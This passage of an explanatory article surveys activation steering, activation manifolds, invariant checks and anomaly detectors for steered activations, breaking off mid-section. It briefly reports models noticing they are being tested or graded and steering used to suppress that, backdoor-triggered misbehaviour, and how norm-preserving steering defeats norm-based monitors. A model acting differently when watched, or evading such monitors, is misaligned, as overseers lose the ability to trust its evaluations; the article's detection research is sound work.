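# Detecting when activation steering pushes a model into physically or logically impossible states

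## Steering, learned manifolds and invariants

Activation steering changes what a neural network does while it runs. An engineer picks a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent some quality such as cheerfulness or turbulence, and adds it to the numbers the network is computing partway through. The network's weights stay the same. A small vector often shifts the output as intended, but a large or badly chosen one can put the network into an internal state that no ordinary input produces. Its output may then make no sense. For example, a simulated fluid may gain mass from nowhere, or a text may both affirm and deny a statement. These outputs break physical or logical rules, many of which a program can check without looking inside the network. It is less clear how much we can infer from a violation about the internal state that produced it.

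### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It swaps each token for a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes layers as blocks that read from the stream and write onto it. An activation is the value of the vector at one layer and one position in the text. It has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model uses the last activation to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.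 In a network that simulates fluids, a position is a patch of the simulated region at one moment.

Transformers already add vectors to the residual stream as part of their normal computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out that a single neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, and they interpret a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. External steering, by contrast, adds its vector whether or not anything in the input would have produced it.

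### Adding a vector

The whole operation fits on one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, a number that scales v. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the name "activation addition" in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), and credited the term "steering vector" to a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues. Their method needs only two prompts. In one example, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation at a chosen layer, and added the scaled difference while the model processed other text. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of continuations with wedding words from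 about 2% to more than 90%.

Two prompts differ in many ways besides the one that matters, so later work mostly averages over more of them. A difference-of-means vector is

v = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B)

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives an example in which A holds harmful prompts, B holds harmless ones, and v is a direction for steering towards or against harmful queries. Averaging removes accidental differences between prompts but keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, wanted or unwanted. The position in the text where the activations are read also matters a good deal. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) held the injection method fixed and varied only the source of the vector. Vectors read at the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour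 succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 21.6% for vectors read at the last token of an answer displaying the behaviour.

A third source of vectors is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active components out of a large stock:

h ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the f's at zero

Each direction d is an SAE feature, and an engineer steers with it by setting v = d. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which its f is large. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that the description therefore comes from the SAE's encoder, while the steering vector comes from its decoder. The description is thus not guaranteed to match the effect of steering with that feature.

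Changing the steering strength α can change what a vector does, as well as how strongly it does it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vector's direction represents one concept and its length represents the amount. Luo and colleagues found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself before it works.

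Activation steering is now used well beyond its first demonstrations. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) used difference-of-means vectors to add and remove vortices in Walrus, a network that simulates fluids and other physical systems. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release so that it would say less often that it was being tested. They used SAE features and vectors from contrasting prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports similar work to suppress the model's awareness of being graded. The card's first version also listed steering vectors among the possible safeguards inside the released Fable 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to improve a small model's mathematics,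 it edited the model's weights. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that this edit was equivalent to a form of activation steering.

### What an activation manifold is, and is not

An activation of 4,096 numbers could be any point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but ordinary inputs seem to reach very little of it. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated that the activations of six small language models use 1 to 3% of the available dimensions. Other researchers have looked directly at the shapes that activations form. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) collects examples of curves, loops and doughnut-shaped surfaces, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds a bowl-shaped surface on which colours are ordered by hue and lightness.

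The days of the week are the simplest case. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a ring in calendar order. They drew a smooth curve through the averages and compared the distances between days with the differences between the model's output probabilities. Distance along the curve correlated with those differences at 0.99, and straight-line distance at 0.89. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. The curve evidently reflects how the model's outputs vary, as well as how its activations are arranged.

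"Activation manifold" is the usual name for the thin, curved region where ordinary activations lie, but it uses the word "manifold" loosely. In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks like flat space when one zooms in far enough, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives a short proof that a language model's activations do not meet this definition. Because the vocabulary is finite, one can number all possible finite texts. The activations they produce therefore form a countable set of points, and the dimension of such a set is exactly zero.

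Schulte and Rügamer have a second objection, which also applies to image models. The layers of a network are Lipschitz maps, so no layer can stretch distances by more than some fixed factor, and such a map cannot raise the dimension of a set. Yet the usual estimates of dimension rise over the early layers, so they cannot be measuring the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer think the estimates reflect how widely the activations spread over different directions. Mabrok's 1 to 3% is open to the same doubt, so while it is fair evidence that activations are concentrated, it is poor evidence for any particular number of dimensions.

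For detecting trouble, "off-manifold" has to be a matter of degree, meaning far from the activations that ordinary inputs produce, by some stated measure of distance or density. If the manifold were just the set of activations that some prompt produces, practically every steered activation would be off it, even when the push was too weak to change a single word of output. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves this for random steering vectors by showing that a steered activation has zero probability of exactly equaling the activation of another prompt. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also treats distance from the manifold as a matter of degree. It assumes that a manifold exists, without specifying its shape, and that outputs become less reliable as the activation moves away from it.

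The choice of ordinary inputs also matters, because a normal activation can lie far from a manifold learned from other inputs. For example, an activation from the middle of a recipe lies far from the ring of weekday activations.

### Three kinds of invariant

An invariant is a relation that every valid state, or every valid sequence of states, must satisfy. The relevant kinds here are conservation laws, symmetries and consistency constraints, each of which has a physical form and a rough counterpart in language.

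A conservation law fixes a total. In a sealed box of fluid the mass, which is the density added up over the whole box, must be the same at every moment. For a language model the obvious counterpart is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. As an alarm this is worthless. The model computes each probability as

p(token) = exp(score of token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

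and these add up to one for any scores whatever, hence for any activation, however badly someone has steered it. The same goes for a fluid simulator with a final step that rescales the density to the correct total. An invariant can only give something away if the network is able to break it.

Checking a symmetry means comparing two runs. If a fluid has no preferred direction, rotating its starting state should rotate its later state in the same way. If f is the simulator, x the starting state and R the rotation, then f(Rx) should equal R f(x), and the size of the difference is the equivariance error. The rule depends on the set-up. For example, turning a fluid heated from below on its side changes the problem, because the heating gives it a preferred direction. The counterpart in language is that rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer, though few paraphrases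 preserve meaning as exactly as a rotation preserves shape.

A consistency constraint relates several quantities in one state. For an ideal gas, pressure, density and temperature obey an equation of state, p = ρRT, where R is here a constant of the gas. Suppose a simulator outputs air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a temperature of 300 kelvin and a pressure of 90,000 pascals. With R = 287, the equation gives a pressure of 103,320 pascals. The difference, −13,320 pascals, is the residual, which would be zero if the equation held. In language, the most basic constraint is "not both A and not-A". Its numerical version requires a model that gives 80% to the bridge being open to give 20% to its not being open. The formula for token probabilities does not enforce this, because the two figures come from separate questions, and a model can answer 80% to one and 60% to the other.

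The equation of state is a state constraint because a checker can test it on a single snapshot. Conservation of mass is a trajectory constraint, since detecting a change in the box's total mass requires comparing snapshots from different times.

### Abnormal, unusual and impossible

Steering can produce an off-manifold activation, an unusual output (one the model would seldom produce unsteered), or an impossible state (one that breaks a law of the system it describes). Any of these can happen without the others, but discussions of steering tend to treat them as one.

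Luo and colleagues show text generated while steering with an SAE feature for scientific testing methods, in which the phrase "the determination of the method for" repeats over and over. The text is highly unusual but not impossible, since it asserts nothing that could be false. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a model's predictions follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 and the aim is to move the mean to 500. Steering in a straight line moves the mean to 500 but makes the curve much too wide. The wider curve is still a valid probability distribution, so it would pass a check on the laws of probability.

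Conversely, an unsteered language model can get a multiplication wrong in a fluent, confident sentence. The sentence describes an impossible state of affairs, but the activations that produced it may be ordinary.

| | Possible state | Impossible state |
|---|---|---|
| **On the manifold** | Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B, asked for the day four days after Monday, puts most of the probability on Friday (Wurgaft and colleagues) | An unsteered model writes that 17 × 24 = 418 (invented example; the product is 408) |
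| **Off the manifold** | Straight-line steering gives a bell curve with the right mean and too much width (*The Shape of Beliefs*) | A strongly steered simulator produces a new vortex, and the mass in a sealed box rises by 5% (invented example) |

Invariant checks separate the columns of this table. Someone worried about steering wants to separate the rows. To get from one to the other takes a chain of inference:

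push → abnormal activation → broken invariant → alarm

Each step between a steering push and an alarm can fail. The push may move an activation from one normal region to another, as ideal steering would. An abnormal activation may still produce a lawful output. Fear and colleagues leave open whether their steered simulator computes a modified but self-consistent physics or only adds the appearance of vortices to its output. A violation of an invariant may also be too small to trigger the check. The detector has to work backwards, inferring an abnormal activation from an alarm, and the strength of that inference depends on how often the same alarm occurs without steering. If a simulator loses mass in one unsteered run out of five, a loss of mass in a steered run is weak evidence that the steering caused it.

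## How an added vector takes activations off the manifold

### Straight lines on a circle

The ring of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B is only roughly circular, but a perfect circle is enough to show what goes wrong. Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, evenly spaced in calendar order, so that neighbours are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. Tuesday and Friday are then 154.3 degrees apart. If an engineer moves an activation from Tuesday to Friday in a straight line, it passes through the inside of the circle, and the midpoint of the line is at a distance from the centre of

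cos(154.3° ÷ 2) = cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22

Both ends of the line are ordinary activations, but no weekday lies near the middle. The midpoint also carries little information about the day, because its distances to the weekdays are similar, ranging from 0.81 for Wednesday and Thursday to 1.22 for Sunday. Halfway along the arc, the same distances are 0.45 and 2.00. Picking out the nearest day would therefore be much harder for a later layer on the line than on the arc. A line between two neighbouring days stays closer to the arc, with a radius of 0.90 at its midpoint.

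Another problem with a fixed steering vector is that the formula h' = h + αv moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. The vector from Tuesday to Friday moves an activation three days later only if it starts at Tuesday. Adding it to Wednesday should give Saturday, but it gives a point at radius 1.76 whose nearest day is Friday. Moving three days along a circle is a rotation, which adding a single fixed vector cannot reproduce.

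Pushing along the tangent to the circle at the starting point changes the radius less. A tangent push of length a changes the radius from 1 to √(1 + a²), so a push of 0.1 gives 1.005, a push of 0.5 gives 1.12, and a push of 2 gives 2.24. For small pushes, the distance from the circle is about a²/2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. This may be one reason why steering often works at moderate strength but reduces fluency as α grows.

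The error also depends on how tightly the manifold curves. On a circle of radius r, a tangent push of length a lands √(r² + a²) − r away from the circle. For a push of length 1, that is 0.005 when the radius is 100 and 0.62 when the radius is 0.5. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) covered the same range of radii with artificial data, placing two classes of points on patches of spheres embedded in a 512-dimensional space. They steered points from one class towards the other, comparing straight-line steering with their own method, which maps activations into coordinates where curved paths become straight, adds the steering vector there, and maps the result back. On the most tightly curved spheres, their method strayed about a third as far from the surface as straight-line steering did.

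They also looked for curvature in real activations, using prompts about traits such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking. For 500 random pairs of activations per trait, they divided the distance along a learned surface by the straight-line distance. On the weekday circle, this ratio is 2.69/1.95, or 1.38, for Tuesday and Friday. Many of their ratios were well above 1. This is weaker evidence of curvature than it looks, because they measured the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Those coordinates have no natural scale, so a flat surface could also give a ratio above 1. Their method also deliberately lengthens paths wherever several autoencoders disagree.

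A circle occupies two of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activation space. A random vector of length 0.5 has only about 0.01 of its length in that plane, so adding it moves an activation almost 0.5 out of the plane, and therefore off the circle. Vectors from real data point in less arbitrary directions, but the difference-of-means formula does not keep them in the plane of a concept.

### What no prompt can reach

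Besides measuring how far a steered activation lies from a circle, one can ask whether any prompt would produce it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt would, whether the steering vector is random or a difference of means.

Suppose a random vector, scaled by α, is added at one position. The result exactly matches another prompt's activation only if the vector equals the difference between the two activations divided by α. Each prompt therefore gives one such vector, and since the possible prompts are countable, so are these vectors. A vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

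A difference-of-means vector is not random, because it comes from the model itself, so the proof puts the randomness in the model's initial weights Θ. It defines a collision function for a steered prompt s and a candidate prompt s':

g(Θ) = ‖activation on s' − steered activation on s‖²

The two activations match if and only if g is zero. In a transformer with smooth activation functions such as GELU, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. This holds with the steering vector included, because the vector is a sum and difference of activations that depend on the same weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, one with no volume, so a single choice of weights for which g is not zero rules out the first case. Mishra and colleagues construct such a choice for every pair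 of prompts. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving a match for any of the countably many pairs. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends this to weights after any finite number of training steps.

The theorem requires at least two prompts on each side of the difference because a vector made from a single pair can produce an activation that an ordinary prompt also produces. For example, adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector at full strength to the "Hate" activation it came from gives exactly the "Love" activation. A further theorem shows that even when a vector is chosen to produce such a match, the steered and ordinary runs may agree at one token but almost surely disagree at the next.

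To test the theorem, Mishra and his co-authors tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the given activation, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. On steered activations, including some pushed towards an "evil" persona, it failed at the first token every time. When they let the algorithm accept the token with the nearest activation instead of an exact match, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, even at high steering strength, and that prompt produced ordinary, unsteered answers. So steering changed the models' behaviour while leaving the activations closer to those of the original prompt than to those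 of any other candidate the algorithm tried.

The theorem is of little use as a basis for an alarm, since it applies even to pushes too weak to change the output. Countable sets can also come very close to every point. For example, the points on a circle whose angle is a rational number of degrees are countable, so a random point on the circle almost surely misses them all, yet some of them are as near to it as one likes. The fact that an activation is unreachable therefore doesn't show how far it is from a reachable one, let alone whether it is harmful. Even steering that follows the weekday ring perfectly passes almost entirely through unreachable points, since a curve has uncountably many points and prompts can account for only countably many. The theorem also concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers round. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* leaves both rounding and near-matches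 to future work, though the inversion test gave the same result on a model with numbers rounded to four bits.

### Harmless and pernicious shifts

Interpretability researchers often replace part of an activation to see how the output changes. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) examines whether such replacements keep activations in their normal range. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius r. Coordinate patching takes the first coordinate from one activation and the second from another. If the two activations are (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, the patched activation is (r, r). It lies √2 times r from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate is within its normal range. The paper proves that among convex shapes only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem,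 because the coordinates vary independently only in such a box.

They then measured three common interventions on language models: adding a difference-of-means vector, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between two runs. For each, they computed the earth mover's distance between normal and altered activations, which is the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into the other. In all three cases, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between two samples of normal activations. SAE reconstruction shifted the activations even though it only encodes and decodes them, without any attempt to steer.

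A shift can be large and have no effect. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and v is a vector with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and nothing after the multiplication changes. Such vectors make up the null space of W, and Grant and colleagues call shifts of this kind harmless. The pernicious ones activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave silent. They illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

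- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive, and otherwise to class B. Class A has two ordinary activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), for which the sum is 0.25 and 0.5. Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), for which the sum is zero. u₃ is zero for all four activations.

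The difference-of-means vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are zero and u₃ is 0.5. The network now answers A, as intended, but only because of a unit that no ordinary input activates. Someone who looked only at the answer would conclude that the network had reached A by its normal route. The average of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), also scores zero, so the network classifies the centre of class A as B. Similarly, the centre of the weekday circle is the average of all seven days but is not close to any of them.

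In the same network, adding (2, 0, 5, −3), or a thousand times that vector, changes none of the three units. The unscaled vector is about seven times as long as the one that activated the silent unit, so a detector that measured only how far an activation had moved would wrongly rank it as the more disruptive of the two.

A push may also have effects that appear only when the context changes. Grant and his co-authors add a third class, C, whose score depends on u₃ and on a number supplied by the context. For the class B input above, the unsteered network answers C only if that number is above 1.25. The push lowers this threshold to 0.75. At a context value of 0.5, the push therefore appears to do what the engineer wanted, but at 0.9 it makes the network answer C, a class that has nothing to do with the vector. No finite set of test prompts can rule out such effects in a large model.

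These toy examples show only that such failures are possible. The same paper provides some evidence that the size of a shift matters. It trained interventions on one part of an artificial task and tested them on another. Interventions that moved activations further from normal transferred less well, and the size of the shift accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

### Steering along the curve

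If steering in a straight line causes problems because it leaves the manifold, steering along the manifold should cause fewer. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by steering along the curves they had drawn through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Each curve is a cubic spline (a series of smoothly joined cubic pieces) in the space of the 64 directions along which layer 28's activations vary most. The curves for weekdays and months are closed loops, while those for letters and ages have two ends.

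They fitted a second spline to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. Taking square roots of the probabilities turns the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, into ordinary straight-line distance (up to a constant factor), so the same curve-fitting method applies. The output spline represents the answers the model gives without steering.

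To steer from one answer to another, they compared two paths:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the two answers, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the activation spline, and s turns a position into an activation. At each of 50 points on a path, the researchers put the activation into the model and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

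On the curved path, the probability moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and his co-authors call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single day. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an interactive account of the experiment, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, in which readers can drag an activation along both paths and watch the probabilities change.

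To put a number on how unnatural a path is, the researchers measured how far each output p lies from the nearest output q on the output spline, and added up the results:

energy = sum over the path of −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The inner sum is the overlap between the two distributions. It is 1 when they are identical, which gives an energy of zero. If q put all its probability on Friday and p put only half there, the overlap would be √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and the point would add 0.35 to the total. The published figures are totals over 50 points, so dividing by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives the typical overlap on each path.

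| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, curved | Typical overlap, straight | Typical overlap, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The curved path has about a third of the energy of the straight path on every task. But an overlap of 0.98 means that most outputs on a straight weekday path were close to natural, and that any large departures came in short stretches, which a monitor could easily miss if it averaged over the whole path. The scale of the energy also differs between tasks. A curved path through the ages has more than five times the energy of a straight path through the weekdays, so a threshold that suited one concept would fail on the other.

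The comparison is also flawed. On the curved path, the researchers replaced only the activation's 64 main components and kept the rest from the prompt. On the straight path they replaced the entire activation, erasing whatever else the model had stored there. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tasks in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* with both paths confined to the 64 components, and the difference almost vanished. On their scale, the weekday energies were 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the curved one, and the straight path did slightly better on months and ages. This does not refute the original result, because neither path steered well in their set-up. On weekdays, the most probable token was a weekday at only 4 to 5% of the points. It remains unclear how much of the original gap is due to curvature.

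The reverse experiment does not have this flaw. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output spline and searched for activations that would produce it. The search began on the straight line and did not use the activation spline, yet it ended closer to that spline than it started. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the curved path, the resulting paths scored 0.77 for weekdays (compared with 0.42 for straight lines), 0.78 for letters (compared with 0.23), and 0.47 for ages, the weakest case (compared with 0.24). This experiment is better evidence than the first that natural outputs and natural activations correspond, at least for concepts as orderly as these.

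The result also holds for surfaces. The researchers gave the model long random walks over a five-by-five grid in which each square had an arbitrary noun, and fitted a curved sheet to the activations. Steering along one direction of the sheet moved the model's predictions across the grid without moving them up or down. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump.

### A car in two places

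Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The model predicts the next frame from a frame and an action (push left, push right or do nothing). Its encoder compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and the researchers drew a spline through the average encoder activations for successive positions of the car.

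They then steered from position −0.4, low in the valley, to position 0.4, near the top of the hill, in 20 steps. Along the spline, the decoded frames show the car driving smoothly up the slope. Along the straight line, the car blurs or seems to be in several places, then jumps to the end. The manifold folds back on itself, so frames at the left-hand wall and at the goal have neighbouring activations even though the car is at opposite ends of the track. As a result, straight-line distance between activations is almost uncorrelated (0.06) with distance along the output curve.

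Distance along the activation spline correlates with distance along the output curve at 0.996. This figure deserves less weight because the researchers computed each position's "output" probabilities from the activation's distance to the spline, not from the predicted frames, so the two curves were bound to resemble each other. The decoded frames are striking, independent evidence, but they come from a single pair of positions.

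A car in two places at once is an impossible state, and a program that located the car in each frame could flag it as a broken state constraint. A blurred frame is harder to judge, since video models also produce blur when their predictions are uncertain. The smooth climb may also be physically impossible, because the spline specifies positions but not speeds, and the engineer decides how many steps the climb takes. Every frame can show a plausible car even when the sequence breaks the equations of motion, so detecting the error requires checking the trajectory.

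### What it costs to know the shape

Manifold steering works in these experiments because the arrangement of concepts such as weekdays is already known. To draw the spline, the researchers needed the correct answer to every prompt and had to decide in advance whether the curve should close into a loop. They also supplied the order of the answers for letters and ages, while for weekdays and months they could read the order off the two main directions in the data. The spline also doesn't give a path between two activations that do not lie on it.

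Few of the qualities people want to steer come with this much structure. Nobody knows whether degrees of flattery lie on a line, a ring or something else, or how to label prompts to find out. Wurgaft and colleagues name flattery, refusal and persuasion as cases that still need testing.

The curved method of Raval and colleagues requires only two labelled sets of examples, as difference-of-means steering does. Oozeer and colleagues trained a network to measure the distance between activations by how much the model's outputs differ. This requires a list of the possible answers, but not their order or labels for individual prompts. The resulting paths had less than a tenth of the energy of either the straight line or the spline on weekdays, and less than half on months. They had more energy than both on letters and ages, and nearly three times as much as the straight line on ages. The method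 also replaced all 4,096 components of the activation, while the other two replaced 64. Without a straight line through the full space for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the learned geometry contributed.

Using a concept's geometry to detect bad steering is harder than using it to steer. An engineer who steers a model from Tuesday to Friday knows to use the curve for days of the week, but a monitor has to work on activations from prompts on any subject. It therefore needs a measure of how normal an activation is, fitted to the model's activations in general.

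## Measuring distance from a model's normal activations

The usual method is to run the model on ordinary text, record its activations at one layer, and fit some description to them. The detector then scores each new activation by how badly it fits that description and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Because the method uses no knowledge of what the activations represent, it works for poetry as well as for fluid flow, but a flag means only that an activation is unlike those the engineer counted as ordinary. Deciding what counts as ordinary is hard for language models because training on web-scale text blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out.

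### The length of an activation

The simplest score is the activation's length, or norm:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

Checking an activation's norm requires fitting only two numbers, the average norm on ordinary inputs and its spread. This test catches crude steering. For example, adding a vector as long as the activation and at right angles to it lengthens the activation by 41%. Smaller pushes tend to go undetected because the norm combines all the dimensions, so a small push changes it little.

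Suppose that activations followed a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, so that each component is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the components average 1, so the norm is about √4,096 = 64. It hardly varies, because the fluctuations of 4,096 squares mostly cancel, and its standard deviation is only about 0.7. Now add a push of 6.4 along the first coordinate. The norm rises to about

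√(64² + 6.4²) = √4,136.96 ≈ 64.3

which is less than half a standard deviation. If the alarm goes off for the longest 1% of ordinary activations, it catches about 3% of the pushed ones. Yet the first coordinate, which used to centre on 0, now centres on 6.4. A test on that coordinate alone, with the same 1% of false alarms, would miss fewer than one push in 10,000. The norm test needs a push of nearly 15 to catch even half.

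The coordinate test has an advantage because the engineer already knows which coordinate to check. An engineer who doesn't know could test all 4,096, raising the threshold to about 4.7 standard deviations to keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%. A push of 6.4 standard deviations along any one coordinate would still set off the alarm about 95% of the time. But if the same push is spread evenly over all the coordinates, each moves by only 0.1 standard deviations, too little to stand out. Testing a list of directions mainly catches pushes close to a direction on the list.

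Some steering methods keep the norm fixed. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two that rotate the activation towards the target instead of adding to it. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) combined all their steering with norm preservation and a clamp on activations in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. Preserving the norm may well help fluency, but it also makes a norm test at the steered layer useless.

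### Allowing for the shape of the data

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring displacement in units of ordinary variation:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together. In the worked example Σ is the identity matrix, so the distance is just the norm and also misses the push of 6.4. The distance improves on the norm when the push is in a direction where activations normally vary little. If the standard deviation along the push were 0.1 instead of 1, the push would count as 64 units and raise the distance from 64 to about 90. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that inputs that trigger misbehaviour, such as by setting off a hidden backdoor,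 are easiest to detect in low-variance dimensions.

These are also the directions where Σ is hardest to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and its estimate is invertible only with more than 4,096 sample activations. Inversion then magnifies the errors in the smallest variances. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* avoids the problem by ignoring correlations and dividing each component by its standard deviation, which requires only a mean and a standard deviation per dimension.

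*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis score with a covariance fitted to each cluster of data did not beat a simpler score without one on any of six language models. The paper compares detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On three of the models, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was within 0.008 of the simpler score's. On GPT-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, it was 0.577, compared with 0.818 for the simpler score.

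Another remedy is to shrink the space first. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and measured Mahalanobis distance only within those directions. They fitted the distance to activations from prompts where the model already showed the target behaviour, and set the threshold ε at the 95th percentile. For each token, they then chose the largest steering strength that satisfied

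d(PCA(h + αv))² ≤ ε²

This is a quadratic inequality in α, so it has a closed-form solution. If no steering strength puts the activation inside the permitted region, the method uses the strength that brings it closest.

Vogels and his co-authors compared the capped method with MERA, which sets the steering strength from a classifier's prediction. In one open-ended task on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, MERA's text collapsed into fragments. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text, was 18.1, compared with 7.9 for the capped method. But plain steering at a fixed strength of 1 had a perplexity of 6.9 and was about as effective. Across all the open-ended tasks, the capped method steered more strongly than a fixed strength did, with slightly higher perplexity. Vogels and his co-authors also found that loosening the threshold slightly improved the steering,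 so damage may not begin at the 95th percentile. They did not report how often activations on either side of that threshold led to bad text.

Their PCA kept 40% of the variance, since distances became unreliable with more, and the remaining 60% lay outside the test.

More data does not fix the problem with curved manifolds. The centre of the weekday ring is the average of its activations, so the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the best possible score, although no weekday lies near it. *Genesis Steering* (2026) states the underlying assumption that activations at the same Mahalanobis distance have the same density. That assumption is reasonable for an egg-shaped cloud but wrong for a ring.

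It is also doubtful whether rare directions are the ones that matter. Nguyen and colleagues define the "collateral damage" of steering as

(h' − h)ᵀ M (h' − h)

where M is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations. Since M appears here without inversion, the measure gives most weight to directions in which activations are usually large, almost the reverse of the Mahalanobis distance. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the damage correlated with accuracy at below −0.9 across six benchmarks. Part of this must be due to steering strength, which increases any measure of displacement and also tends to lower accuracy. Still, a push in a direction the model rarely uses may be very abnormal and do little harm. The formula also requires the unsteered activation h, which the person steering has but an outside monitor may not.

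### Neighbours and reconstructions

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about shape. It stores ordinary activations and scores a new one by its distance to the k-th nearest. A refinement, the local outlier factor, allows for some regions being more crowded than others:

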